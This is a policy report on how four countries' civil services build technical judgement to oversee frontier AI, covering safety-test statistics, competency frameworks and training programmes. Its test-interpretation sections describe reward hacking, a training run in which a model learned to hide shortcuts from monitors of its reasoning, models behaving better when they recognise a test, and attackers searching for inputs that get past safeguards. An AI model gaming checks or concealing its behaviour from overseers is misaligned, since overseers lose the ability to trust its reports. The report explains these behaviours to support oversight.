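# How civil services in India, the UK, the US and Singapore build the technical judgement to oversee frontier AI

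## What overseeing frontier AI asks of officials in four countries

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can write software, analyse scientific data and carry out long tasks on a computer. Governments want to oversee them because the same abilities can help a criminal or a hostile state, and because a model that acts with little supervision can do damage nobody intended. The officials who get this job rarely trained for it. In India, the United Kingdom and Singapore, many senior posts go to generalists, who are chosen for broad administrative ability and moved between policy fields. The United States hires more technical specialists but puts political appointees above them.

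An official in this position needs technical judgement, which is the ability to tell what technical evidence about an AI system does and does not show, and to decide accordingly. This doesn't require full expertise, just as a judge can weigh a pathologist's testimony without knowing how to perform an autopsy, though the judge may weigh it badly.

Officials' technical judgement is hard to keep current because the frontier moves. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines frontier models as the most capable foundation models, which are expensive general-purpose models that companies use to build many different applications. Its examples from March 2025 included OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1. Newer models have since overtaken both, so what an official learned in 2025 about the limits of those two is now largely out of date.

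### The decisions

An oversight decision is an official choice about an AI system or its developer. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, including missing definitions of acceptable harm, no independent verification of safety claims, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to halt a model's deployment. If Parliament closed any of these gaps, someone in government would have a new decision to make.

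The most basic question is whether a developer's safety tests are adequate. Suppose a company reports that its model failed a set of hacking tasks. The model may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it too little time, poor tools or clumsy instructions. Bommasani and colleagues noted that AI still lacked a rigorous science of testing, so an official has no settled rule for how much testing effort is enough. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, points out that a high benchmark score (a mark on a standard set of tasks) does not establish that an institution can rely on a model, because leading models excel in difficult fields but still fail at some apparently simpler things, such as certain kinds of counting.

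Officials also decide what a standard should require and who must meet it. Many proposals set a threshold, such as the amount of computation used to train a model or the number of people who use it. Bommasani and colleagues regard thresholds as imperfect but necessary, and want governments to be able to replace the measure as well as update the number. The measure may need replacing because, by Xavier's account, much of the recent progress comes from further training after the first, very large training run, and from letting a model compute for longer before it answers. A company could therefore stay under a limit on training computation and still release a more capable model than a rival above it.

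When an incident is reported, officials also have to decide whether it was a harm, a near miss or a false alarm, whom to warn, and whether to ask the developer to restrict the model. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warns that a major incident involving AI agents, systems that carry out complex tasks with little human supervision, could unfold faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments are designed to handle. A ministry that starts looking for people who understand such an incident only after it begins will probably be too late.

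Governments can leave some of the checking to outside auditors, as the White House has encouraged American developers to do. Officials must then judge whether the auditor is competent. They need to find out whether its staff tested the model or only read the company's documents, whether they could run demanding tests if they had access, and who pays them. Officials who cannot tell a strong model test from a weak one will struggle to do this, so they still need much of the same technical judgement even though auditors reduce their workload.

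All these decisions face what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma". Officials may fix a poor rule in place if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for better evidence. Xavier proposes that institutions agree in advance on triggers, such as a certain model capability or pattern of incidents, that would automatically lead to stricter access controls or a suspension. The proposal is sensible, though untested, and officials would have to make the hard technical choice earlier, when they pick the triggers.

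### Using AI and overseeing it

Governments often group two different abilities under "AI skills": using AI at work, and overseeing AI systems and the companies that make them.

An official who uses a chatbot to summarise 3,000 replies to a public consultation needs to give clear instructions, keep personal data out of unapproved tools and notice when the chatbot has invented something. She can check any line of the summary by opening the reply it came from.

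The official may also receive a developer's report that its model tried 200 times to break into a protected network and never succeeded. She has to judge whether 200 failures support the claim that the model is safe to release. She cannot settle this by opening a file, and practice with a chatbot will not help her much. If the attempts were independent, the result rules out only success rates above about 1.5 percent, with 95 percent confidence. At that rate, an attacker who tried a thousand times would expect about fifteen successes. She also needs to know whether the model had the best available tools, whether the company will release the version it tested, and whether the model behaved differently because it could tell that it was in a test.

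The skill may not transfer in the other direction either. A specialist who could answer every question about the hacking test might still summarise the consultation poorly, because he does not know which objections have legal weight or which organisations the ministry must consult.

The two abilities overlap in procurement, where a buyer has to read a vendor's evidence critically. But official plans tend to focus on buying and using AI. *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a summary from the Indian government's Press Information Bureau (PIB), includes a recommendation to train officials and regulators "to support informed procurement and responsible AI use". A country could fully follow that recommendation and still have nobody able to question a frontier developer's tests.

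### Four civil services

India selects its administrative elite through a Union Public Service Commission examination, which consists of a preliminary paper, a longer set of written papers and an interview. About a million people apply each year for roughly a thousand places across the higher services. The highest-ranked candidates can enter the Indian Administrative Service, whose officers run districts early in their careers and ministries later. Many hold engineering degrees, but governments commonly move them within two years between fields as different as public health and electricity, so an officer who has just learned to interpret tests of AI models may be managing irrigation a year later.

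The British civil service has a similar generalist ideal, which a committee under Lord Fulton famously attacked in 1968. The committee reported that the service still rested on "the philosophy of the amateur". It found that administrators changed jobs too often to master any subject, while scientists and engineers sat in separate classes and seldom had authority to match their knowledge. It recommended a single grading structure, administrators who specialised in a field, and a college to train them. The government opened the Civil Service College in 1970, but the generalist tradition outlasted both the college and its successor, the National School of Government, which a later government closed in 2012. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee was still warning that government cannot manage AI safety unless it can assemble the right skills.

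American federal agencies recruit for specific jobs, each with its own qualifications, so an agency that wants an AI specialist can advertise for one. The person hired may stay in that field for decades. About 4,000 political appointees rank above the career staff, and most of them leave when the president does. An agency may well employ people with the relevant knowledge, but several layers below the person who decides.

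A few hundred members of the Administrative Service lead Singapore's public service of roughly 150,000. Many enter through government scholarships won at about eighteen, and the service rotates them through ministries and public agencies to prepare them for the top posts. Rotation limits their expertise in any one field, as it does in India. But because there are so few of them, the government can realistically train every senior generalist it has.

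### Who holds which powers in late 2026

A country can publish detailed guidance on AI safety without obliging any company to follow it. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares official documents up to 15 August 2026 and assesses their legal force separately from their detail. It reports that none of the four countries had a comprehensive national AI statute on that date. It compares only the written rules and does not estimate how well anyone enforces them.

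**United States.** Federal agencies apply existing laws in their own sectors, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology maintains a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety in January 2025. In September 2026 leading developers signed a safety accord with the White House, which has a task force to follow it up. Stan (2026) reported on 6 December, in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, that the Director of National Intelligence, a political appointee, chairs the task force and that the pledges remain voluntary. When the accord was signed, the administration was considering making them binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

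States have gone further. California passed a law in September 2025 that requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, summarises a White House framework that would override state AI laws and create no new regulatory bodies. The framework was still a proposal in July.

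**United Kingdom.** Existing regulators, such as the Information Commissioner's Office and the Financial Conduct Authority, apply five general principles within their own fields. The AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but it is not a regulator and depends on companies' cooperation. The Commons committee observed that nothing guarantees the institute will see a model before release, or that anyone will act when its assessment differs from the company's.

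UK ministers have begun to seek firmer powers. On 12 October 2026 the Cabinet Office said the government would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and related rules to require reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. Days later the government tabled a clause that would let it inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). In its report of 18 November, the committee still listed statutory access to models among the missing powers.

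**Singapore** relies on non-binding frameworks alongside sectoral law. Its general framework advises organisations on internal governance and human involvement, and they can use AI Verify, a testing scheme, to support their claims. The Infocomm Media Development Authority added a framework for AI agents in January 2026. Prabhakar and colleagues note that Singapore can revise these frameworks faster than a statute, but that the frameworks carry no penalties and depend heavily on companies choosing to adopt them.

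India's position is changing fastest. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology released its AI Governance Guidelines on 5 November 2025. They set out seven principles, including "Innovation over Restraint", and rely on existing information technology and data protection laws, sectoral regulators such as the Reserve Bank of India, and voluntary measures by companies. The drafting committee also wanted a national database of AI incidents and a better-resourced safety institute. In December 2025 the government told the upper house of parliament that India did not need a single AI law at that stage.

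In April 2026 the ministry set up the AI Governance and Economic Group, which Digital India's *Government Constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026) describes as the central body for developing and coordinating AI governance policy. The electronics minister chairs it. Vikaspedia's *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy* lists among the group's members the government's principal scientific adviser, its chief economic adviser and the top officials of four departments and ministries, several of whom usually come from the Indian Administrative Service. The group can coordinate ministries, issue guidelines and study gaps in the law, but its terms of reference give it no explicit power to demand a model test or stop a release. A separate committee of academics, industry figures and policy experts provides technical advice, according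 to News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026).

Within weeks, unnamed senior officials told Aryan, for *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (2026), that they expected the group to push for one legal framework covering AI companies. IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) reported on 8 October that the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had promised a consultation paper on regulation within a month. On 23 October he said that AI's risks now warranted a law, a reversal that EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) contrasts with the December statement. The consultation paper is late, which the ministry attributes to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper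 delayed* (2026).

Officials in these countries have few binding powers over frontier AI, so they seldom impose fines or refuse licences. Most of their regulatory decisions, which a study of formal enforcement alone would miss, are about whether to ask a company for another test, what a voluntary framework should recommend, whether to warn a minister, or whether to accept a developer's claim.

### Four ways to judge training

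Donald Kirkpatrick, an American specialist in workplace training, proposed in 1959 that organisations judge a course at four levels. These levels apply to courses on AI oversight as follows.

| Level | What it measures | Example for AI oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction | Whether participants liked the course and found it relevant | A satisfaction form on the last day |
| Learning | Whether they gained knowledge or skill | Before and after the course, officials read a flawed test report and say what is missing |
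| Behaviour | Whether they work differently afterwards | Six months later, they ask developers for the missing information |
| Results | Whether the organisation achieves more | Weak safety claims no longer pass unchallenged, and sound ones get through without needless delay |

Success at one level does not mean success at the next. People can enjoy a course and learn little from it. An Indian or Singaporean officer may learn a great deal and then rotate to a post where they cannot use it, so the learning never changes their behaviour. A British official may ask a developer the right question but get no answer because they lack the legal power to require one, so the change in behaviour does not improve the result.

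Results are also the hardest level to observe. If no harm occurs, officials may have prevented it, or they may have approved a badly tested model and been lucky. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to examine the evidence the officials had and the reasons they gave at the time.

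## Deciding what officials must be able to judge

Governments use competency frameworks to list what officials in a given role must know and be able to do. Trainers use these lists to design courses and managers use them to fill posts, so an ability that isn't listed probably won't be taught.

To decide what its officials must be able to judge, a ministry can first list the decisions they make about AI developers. It can then identify the technical question in each decision, assign that question to a role, and set how deeply someone in that role must understand it. This works better than starting from the technology, which tends to produce a list of textbook topics such as neural networks, training data and bias. An official can master all of these and still not know what to do with a company's safety report.

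### From a decision to a role

Suppose a ministry must decide whether to accept a developer's claim that its new model will not help criminals break into computer networks. Some of the questions it faces are legal or political, such as whether it has the power to object and what effects a delay would have. The technical question is whether the developer's tests support the claim.

That question is too broad to assign to anyone, but developers' own reports show how to divide it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), about one of the company's most advanced models, has separate headings for several areas where a claim of safety can fail: elicitation (how hard testers worked to draw out what the model can do), testing by outside organisations, the model's awareness that it is being tested, and its robustness to attempts to get round its safeguards.

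A specialist can check the elicitation by trying harder to draw out the model's abilities and seeing whether it does better. The official who decides cannot do that and doesn't have to, but she needs to know that weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, and to ask about it before she accepts the result.

To fix the depth, a ministry can look for the mistakes that would reverse the decision and require enough understanding to notice them. An official who cannot explain how a neural network learns may still decide well. One who hears "we found nothing" as "there is nothing to find" will eventually approve something she should have questioned. Applied to four common oversight decisions, the procedure gives roughly this:

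| Decision | Technical question inside it | What the deciding official must be able to do | What the specialist must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept a safety test | Do the trials show how the model will behave in real use? | Say what the result rules out and ask what the testers left out | Repeat the test, strengthen it and look for flaws |
| Set a threshold | Does the measure track what a model can do? | See how a company could stay under the limit and still release a dangerous model | Compare possible measures with the results of model tests |
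| Respond to an incident | What caused it, and could it happen again? | Choose a response while the cause is uncertain, and say what evidence would change it | Reconstruct the event from the system's records |
| Accept an outside auditor | Could this auditor have found a serious fault? | Ask what access, time and tools the auditor had | Give the auditor a model with a known fault and see whether it turns up |

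### Three tiers

The table leaves out most civil servants because they never make decisions of this kind. A framework therefore needs three tiers: all staff, the officials who make these decisions, and the specialists who do the testing.

The tier for all staff is very large. In India alone, the Capacity Building Commission's *Mission Karmayogi* (2025), a presentation on the national training programme of that name, counts more than 3 million civil servants in central government, 22 million in the states and 5 million in urban local bodies. Staff at this tier need to know what AI tools get wrong, which data to keep out of them and how to recognise a possible incident. A clerk doesn't need statistics about failure rates, but she should know whom to tell if she notices that an AI agent has altered records nobody asked it to touch.

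Few officials are in the tier that decides, and rank is a poor guide to who belongs in it. The permanent head of an agriculture ministry may never see a model test, while a fairly junior official may write the one-page summary that a minister reads before calling a developer. That junior official needs the full technical judgement of this tier, because the minister will probably see nothing else.

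Specialists design and run model tests, and know current methods well enough to find weaknesses in other people's tests. They also have to explain results to people who could not have run the tests themselves.

A sensible framework would require the deciding officials to follow an argument from evidence to conclusion, and to recognise when a question is beyond them. An official who cannot follow the reasoning has no way to tell a thorough adviser from a careless one, or to judge between two who disagree. She may also fail to notice that an adviser has answered a slightly different question from the one the decision depends on. How much officials need to know is open to dispute, because teaching statistics to generalists who will move to another field in two years may seem wasteful if the government employs good specialists, and an official with a little knowledge may overrule an adviser who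 has a lot.

It should also describe tasks rather than facts about particular models, which soon go out of date. The reasoning in the two examples below would have applied to the models of 2020 and will probably apply to the next ones.

### No failures in 300 trials

A developer reports that its testers tried 300 times to obtain dangerous outputs from a model and never got one. That result does not prove that the failure rate is zero, or low enough to ignore.

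The 1.5 percent limit for the 200 failed break-ins came from a statistical shortcut called the rule of three. If a test produces no failures in *n* independent trials, the highest failure rate compatible with the result, at 95 percent confidence, is about 3/*n*. With 300 trials, that is 1 percent.

The rule comes from the chance of 300 clean trials in a row, which is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ if the model fails with probability *p* on each trial. This equals 0.05 when *p* is just under 1 percent. If the true rate were 1 percent, testers would see a clean run this long only about one time in twenty. The result is therefore hard to reconcile with a much higher rate but consistent with any lower one.

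A failure rate of 1 percent would produce 10,000 dangerous outputs in a million uses. The true rate may well be zero, but 300 clean trials cannot rule out a rate of 1 percent. To bring the upper bound down to one in a million, the testers would need about 3 million clean trials. They could run that many if software graded the answers, but they could hardly do so if a chemist had to read each one.

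Whether 1 percent is acceptable depends on the harm. An official might tolerate it for rude replies and reject it for working instructions for a weapon. That choice is the official's to make, and no specialist can make it on technical grounds.

Even the 1 percent figure assumes that the trials are independent and the grading is reliable, and the official should ask about both. If the testers wrote 30 questions and asked each one ten times, they may have learned little more than they would have from 30 trials, and the bound moves towards 10 percent. If the graders miss half of the dangerous outputs, the bound doubles to 2 percent.

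The assumption most likely to fail is that the trials resemble real use. Testers may ask short questions in English, while real users hold long conversations in Hindi or Malay, upload documents, and connect the model to other software. A clean result is then evidence about how the model handles short English questions, but gives officials little basis for judging these other uses.

A model can also behave differently when it is being tested. Schoen and Nitishinskaya, researchers at the AI testing organisation Apollo Research and at OpenAI, write that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of behavioural tests. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, more trials of the same kind will make the developer more confident without making its estimate of the model's behaviour more accurate.

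The rule of three doesn't hold against a determined attacker, because it treats each use as a random draw from the same pool as the trials, while an attacker searches for inputs that work. Suppose one phrasing in 100,000 gets past the model's safeguards. Three hundred random trials have about a 0.3 percent chance of hitting it, so the test would almost certainly miss it. An attacker can have software generate variations, keep whichever come closest, and continue until one succeeds. The attacker can then reuse that phrasing with a failure rate close to zero and publish it for others.

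Persistence also helps him. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, 300 attempts give him a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

An official worried about attackers should therefore ask about effort as well as the number of trials. She should find out how many skilled people tried to defeat the safeguards, how long they had, what tools they used, and whether they stopped because they ran out of ideas or time. Google's report covers resistance to attack under its own heading, with separate parts for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological harm. An official who reads only the results of ordinary trials will miss the pages most relevant to this risk.

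### A fall of 61 percent

The second example has simpler arithmetic and a mistake that is easier to make. Developers train models partly by scoring their work on tasks, and a model sometimes finds a shortcut that earns the score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For instance, a model asked to repair a program may alter the checks so that the broken program passes. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read that reasoning to catch shortcuts.

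*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in that reasoning over the course of training, according to the full safety report, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong.

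An official who saw only that figure would naturally conclude that the penalty had made the model take far fewer shortcuts. She might agree that the developer should use the same penalty on its next model, or accept a plan to supervise the model by reading its reasoning.

Both decisions would be wrong, because signs of reward hacking in the model's actual solutions rose by 26 percent during the same run. The model had mostly learned not to mention its shortcuts, and the share it left unmentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

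In rough terms, of every 100 shortcuts at the start of training, the model took about 11 silently and mentioned 89. If the total grew by 26 percent, as the signs of hacking did, there would be 126 at the end. The model would have taken about 46 of these silently, four times as many as before, and mentioned about 80. The number it mentioned would therefore have fallen by only about a tenth. The 61 percent figure is much larger, but it measures how often certain words appeared, and a model can mention a shortcut once where it used to discuss it at length.

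A supervisor who read all the reasoning could have caught at most 89 percent of the shortcuts at the start of the run, and at most 64 percent by the end.

The official could have exposed the problem by asking, "How did you count the shortcuts that the model did not mention?" A developer that had read only the reasoning could not have answered, and she would have known that the 61 percent did not measure behaviour. A developer that had also inspected the solutions would have had to give her the other figures. Asking the question requires no knowledge of how training works. An experienced administrator has probably met a similar trick before, such as a police station reducing its recorded thefts by not writing them down.

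A good follow-up question is what the developer compared the run with. Google compared it with a similar run in which the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Pressure on the reasoning therefore probably caused the silence in the first run. The evidence is limited because that run was small and was not part of any production model. It does not show that Gemini 4 Argon itself hides its shortcuts.

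Google published all of these figures, but they appear more than 90 pages into the report, and a busy official will usually rely on someone else's summary. Whoever writes that summary has to understand why the rise from 11.2 to 36.4 percent belongs in it.

### What the existing frameworks cover

India has the structure best suited to the procedure described above. Aditi P's *iGOT Karmayogi* explains that the country's Framework of Roles, Activities and Competencies ties each civil service post to the behavioural, functional and domain competencies it requires. Behavioural competencies are general habits such as collaboration, functional ones are skills for performing a role, and domain ones belong to a policy field. The government introduced the system to replace training based on seniority. A ministry could list "reviews developers' safety tests" as an activity for a particular post and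 attach the necessary competency to it.

It is hard to tell whether any ministry has done so. The Capacity Building Commission reports that its current model contains 13 behavioural and 21 functional competencies, along with domain ones, but its presentation does not name them. *Public Sector Transformation and Innovation*, which appears to be one entry from the government's dictionary of competencies, lists AI with blockchain and the Internet of Things as an innovation officials should be aware of, but that awareness would not help anyone with the 300 trials.

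India also has an AI-specific framework, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Empowering Public Sector Leadership* (2025). It lists regulating the development and use of AI as one of the two main reasons officials need new skills, alongside policy development. Its introductory primer covers several of the right ideas, including overfitting, in which a model performs very well on its training data and much worse on new data, and adversarial attacks, in which someone crafts an input to deceive a system. An official who understood both would have good reason to doubt that 300 clean trials are conclusive.

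But the ministry maps tasks to officials by following the stages of a government AI project, from planning through deployment to monitoring. Secretaries and joint secretaries, the most senior group, approve the choice of vendor and the final deployment. Directors and deputy secretaries draft the criteria for choosing vendors and analyse statistics on the model's performance, while more junior staff collect data and watch dashboards. Two of the tasks refer to "building performance" and "building efficiency", apparently left over from an example about managing buildings.

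No task in this map involves a frontier model that the government is not building or buying. An official who follows the map will learn to question a vendor, a useful skill that overlaps with oversight. But the map does not show her that she may also have to judge a company that has no contract with her ministry and would lose no sale by declining to answer.

The map also sorts people by seniority, and it makes the most senior group responsible for reviewing a model's outputs and identifying possible bias. The secretary of an Indian ministry is unlikely ever to do this herself. It would be more realistic to ask that she be able to question the person who did it.

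*Government proposes dedicated AI Governance Board to oversee application approvals* reports that the AI framework recommended a board to evaluate and approve AI applications, which could have made the need more obvious. The board's members would be deciding officials in the full sense, and would have to read test results and accept or reject them. More recent official material leans towards teaching officials to use AI. PIB's *Sādhana Saptah 2026* (2026), on a national week of civil service learning held in April, lists prompt engineering and automation platforms among the topics of its technology theme.

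Singapore's published plans are strongest on the tier for all staff. *Launch of Institute of Digital Government (Factsheet)* (2026), from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), announced an academy to train the whole public service in digital, data and AI skills. Every officer must complete modules on cybersecurity, data protection and AI literacy. Optional courses go deeper into areas such as data governance and AI applications, and senior officers get leadership training on the opportunities and challenges of digital change.

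The factsheet does not mention judging a developer's tests. It is only a short announcement, so the academy's detailed competencies may still cover this, but the academy's stated purpose is to help officers design digital services and adopt new technology safely. An officer in the Infocomm Media Development Authority, which wrote Singapore's framework for AI agents, needs different preparation from one who is putting a chatbot on a benefits website.

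The United States came closest to separating the use of AI from its oversight, at least on paper. The AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024), a report to President Biden, listed "leveraging AI in government" and "building AI regulatory and policy capacity" as separate priorities. The task force planned to meet both mainly by hiring, including data scientists and statisticians to build and test models.

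Nine months before Biden left office, the task force proposed much less for the leaders above these specialists. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets personnel policy for federal agencies, would add data and AI literacy to the competencies for the Senior Executive Service, the top layer of career officials. The general workforce would learn about the benefits, risks and limitations of AI. The plan therefore gave the officials who make decisions little more than a senior version of the general course.

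OPM also has a separate list of the competencies needed for AI-related positions, which Congress required in a 2020 law on the use of AI in government. The list is aimed at the specialists who hold those positions, so even an excellent entry on model tests would not reach most of the political appointees above them, who often make the final decision.

The UK has the opposite problem, because its digital and data essentials are for all senior civil servants, including those who run prisons or pay farm subsidies. Senior civil servants are at the right level for many oversight decisions, but a list that suits all of them has to stay general. The UK needs an additional list for the few who must decide what to do when the AI Security Institute's findings differ from a company's.

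The entry for deciding officials could be short. Given a developer's test report, an official should be able to state the highest failure rate consistent with the results, explain how the trials might differ from real use or a deliberate attack, and identify the missing result most likely to change the decision. Governments should attach this entry to posts rather than grades. The requirement would then apply to an Indian or Singaporean officer when she rotates into AI policy, and to her successor when she leaves.

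## Teaching AI to whole civil services

Most government AI training is for the largest tier, the staff who will never make an oversight decision. It is usually an AI literacy course, a short course for everyone on what AI is and how to use it responsibly. These courses deal almost entirely with using AI. The few evaluations of them rely mostly on participants' self-reports, and none has examined a regulatory decision.

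There are good reasons to teach officials how to use AI. Reboot Democracy's *From Curiosity to Capability* describes a child protection worker in Victoria, Australia, who had no AI training and used ChatGPT to help draft a report for the Children's Court. The worker pasted in confidential family details and didn't notice that the chatbot's text understated signs of danger. An hour of instruction might have prevented both mistakes. Officials in every department handle similarly sensitive documents, so preventing such errors means training nearly all of them.

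The main programmes differ more in who attends than in what they teach.

| Programme | Who attends | Length | Main content | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India: AI courses on iGOT Karmayogi | Open to over 15 million registered officials | 44 minutes to 8 hours 40 minutes | AI basics, ethics, uses in government | Varies by course |
| UK: One Big Thing 2025, "AI for All" | All civil servants, though many don't take part in a typical year | One hour, plus departmental activities | Confident and responsible use | None announced |
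| Singapore: AI literacy course | All 150,000 public officers, compulsory | Not published | AI's potential and limits, responsible use | None announced |
| US: General Services Administration series | Government employees who sign up | Varies by session | Buying, leading and building AI projects | None announced |
| US: InnovateUS | Public employees who sign up, mostly in states and cities | Self-paced | Using generative AI and avoiding its risks | Surveys before and after |

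### India's catalogue

iGOT Karmayogi is the online platform of India's Mission Karmayogi. By January 2026 its users had completed more than 70 million courses on all subjects, according to the Capacity Building Commission's *Global Digital Capacity Building Alliance* (2026). That is fewer than five courses per user. In March the government told the lower house of parliament that the platform hosted 105 courses on AI and emerging technologies. GConnect's *Government Prioritising AI Upskilling of Employees Through iGOT Karmayogi Platform* reports that they cover AI in education, office work, agriculture and public health, as well as AI security and cybersecurity.

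The *Indicative List of AI courses*, attached to an official memorandum of 24 March 2026, gives a better idea of what officials study. The Tea Board, which promotes and regulates India's tea trade, has posted it for its own staff, which suggests that the government wanted it to circulate widely. The list has 19 entries. Twelve take less than two hours, and the median is 1 hour 34 minutes. Twelve are for beginners, seven are intermediate and none is advanced. Finishing the whole list would take about 51 hours, including nearly four spent repeating a course that appears in both English and Hindi.

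No course title on the list mentions testing a model or judging a developer's evidence, though the teachers are often excellent. The Indian Institute of Technology Madras provides three of the introductory courses, and its sister institute in Hyderabad has a 90-minute course on the concepts behind large language models, the kind of AI that powers chatbots. Three other titles mention ethics or responsible use. The longest course, at 8 hours 40 minutes, is Vanderbilt University's on prompt engineering, which means writing instructions for a chatbot.

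Some of these courses would still help an overseer. An official who understands how language models produce text will be less surprised when a model fails at something easy. The same memorandum separately lists courses on other subjects, including one from Johns Hopkins University on analysing and interpreting large-scale programmes. Judging by its title, that course concerns what can be concluded from a set of results, so it may prepare an official for the 300 clean trials better than most of the AI courses.

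In a February 2026 proposal, India's Capacity Building Commission asks how to design separate training pathways for senior leaders, middle managers and frontline staff, and assigns "strategic oversight" to the leaders. It also names algorithmic auditing among the skills that may be missing, and asks how to prepare staff to supervise AI agents. But the Commission, like the electronics ministry in its framework, mostly has in mind the AI that government itself uses.

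India also uses outside providers. Apolitical (2026), a company that trains public servants online, counted 100,000 Indian civil servants among its learners in May. That is less than 1 percent of the number of officials registered on iGOT.

### Britain's annual hour

One Big Thing is a yearly campaign in which every British civil servant is supposed to learn about the same subject. The subject was data in 2023, innovation in 2024 and AI in 2025. The 2025 round, "AI for All", opened that October with four 15-minute online modules, after which departments ran their own activities. It aimed to make civil servants "more confident and responsible users of AI", according to Modern Civil Service's *One Big Thing 'AI for All' is live* (2025). Only 28 percent had felt confident using AI at work. When ministers announced the plan, Markson's *All civil servants to get AI training* (2025) reported that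 the government was also asking staff to look for ways to streamline their jobs with AI.

According to the launch announcement, the modules will cover responsible use, but the announcement describes seven promising applications of AI in public services and no failures. One of these applications could have made a good exercise in technical judgement. More than 5,800 government communicators use a drafting tool called Assist and save three hours a week on average, which the announcement equates to over £7.5 million a year. If all 5,800 saved three hours in each of 46 working weeks, they would save about 800,000 hours, and £7.5 million would work out at a little over £9 an hour, which is below the UK's minimum wage. The time and money figures probably rest on different numbers of users or hours. A civil servant who learned to do this sum, and to ask who had measured the three hours, could apply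 the same checks to a developer's test report.

On 27 October 2026 the government opened a permanent institution to work alongside the campaign, the National School of Government and Public Services, fourteen years after its predecessor closed. It has a residential campus near York and plans regional hubs. According to the Cabinet Office's *Minister launches new campus for National School of Government* (2026), the school's AI training will range from tools that cut clerical work to cloud engineering, and should help civil servants "go further in deploying AI".

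This year's One Big Thing theme is "AI in Action", which the National School of Government and Public Services classes as a skill every civil servant needs. The school has not published the hours involved or any test. It also offers specialist training, including through a College for National Security, so it could run a course for the few officials who deal with frontier developers, though it did not mention one in its opening announcements.

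### Compulsory training in Singapore

Singapore is the only one of the four countries that requires every public officer to learn about AI. In October 2025 it launched a compulsory course on AI's potential, its limitations and how to use it responsibly. A few weeks later, MDDI (2025) told parliament that about 80 percent of officers had already used Pair Chat, the government's general chatbot, and that officers had built more than 20,000 specialised bots for jobs such as answering questions about procurement. Most officers had probably tried the technology before they took the course. Optional courses range from prompt engineering to machine learning techniques.

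The government planned to bring this training together in the Institute of Digital Government, a partnership between MDDI and the existing Civil Service College. MDDI had announced the academy's compulsory and optional modules in March 2026. The institute was due to launch in the third quarter of that year, and in July Chan (2026) said in *Speech by Minister Chan Chun Sing at Public Service Festival* that the government would establish it "from September 2026". It is unclear whether it opened on schedule.

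Chan, the minister in charge of the public service, promised training for everyone from ministers and permanent secretaries to new recruits. He also told officers to check AI's output for invented facts and for the effects of data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a system learns from. This goes further than a typical AI literacy course. But his advice was about officers' own use of AI tools, and he urged every agency to start by redesigning one process that takes too much time or money.

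Because Singapore's training is compulsory, adding 20 minutes on how to read a test result would ensure that every official who later rotated into AI policy had seen the idea at least once. Britain could not count on this, because many civil servants skip its training campaign.

### The United States trains buyers and volunteers

The United States has no single AI course for its federal workforce. The AI Training Act, which Congress passed in 2022, requires the Office of Management and Budget to provide training for a narrower group, the officials who buy goods and services for federal agencies and manage the resulting programmes. The training must cover how AI works, what risks it poses and how to identify reliable and safe systems. Of the four countries' mass programmes, this one is designed with the most focus on oversight, because buyers have to question vendors' evidence.

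The US General Services Administration, which runs much of the federal government's purchasing, has opened an AI training series to a wider audience, with separate tracks for buyers, for leaders and policy staff, and for technical staff. The policy track could reach the people who advise on frontier AI, but attendance is voluntary and nobody assigns officials to it based on the decisions they make.

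Individual departments also train their own staff. The State Department has introduced roughly 55,000 people to generative AI in two years while expanding an internal chatbot called StateChat, according to Nextgov/FCW's *How the State Department is Putting AI to Work*. Federal policy encourages this. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* describes executive orders, budget office memos and a July 2025 action plan that together push agencies to adopt AI faster.

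Senior officials can apply for the AI Government Leadership Program, which the Partnership for Public Service (2025), a non-profit, has run since 2019. It is free for participants and takes six half days over three months, far longer than most courses in this section. The organisers say it is "not a technical training" and aim to teach decision-makers about AI's opportunities. The programme reaches the right officials and is long enough to teach them how to interpret a model test, but it is not designed to do so.

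State and local employees are more likely to learn from InnovateUS, a non-profit that offers free courses. It has trained more than 250,000 people in all 50 states and the District of Columbia, although that total includes people who took courses on data analysis and designing services around their users. InnovateUS's *At-your-own pace online courses* describes a two-part course on responsible AI, with one part on using generative AI in government and the other on its risks.

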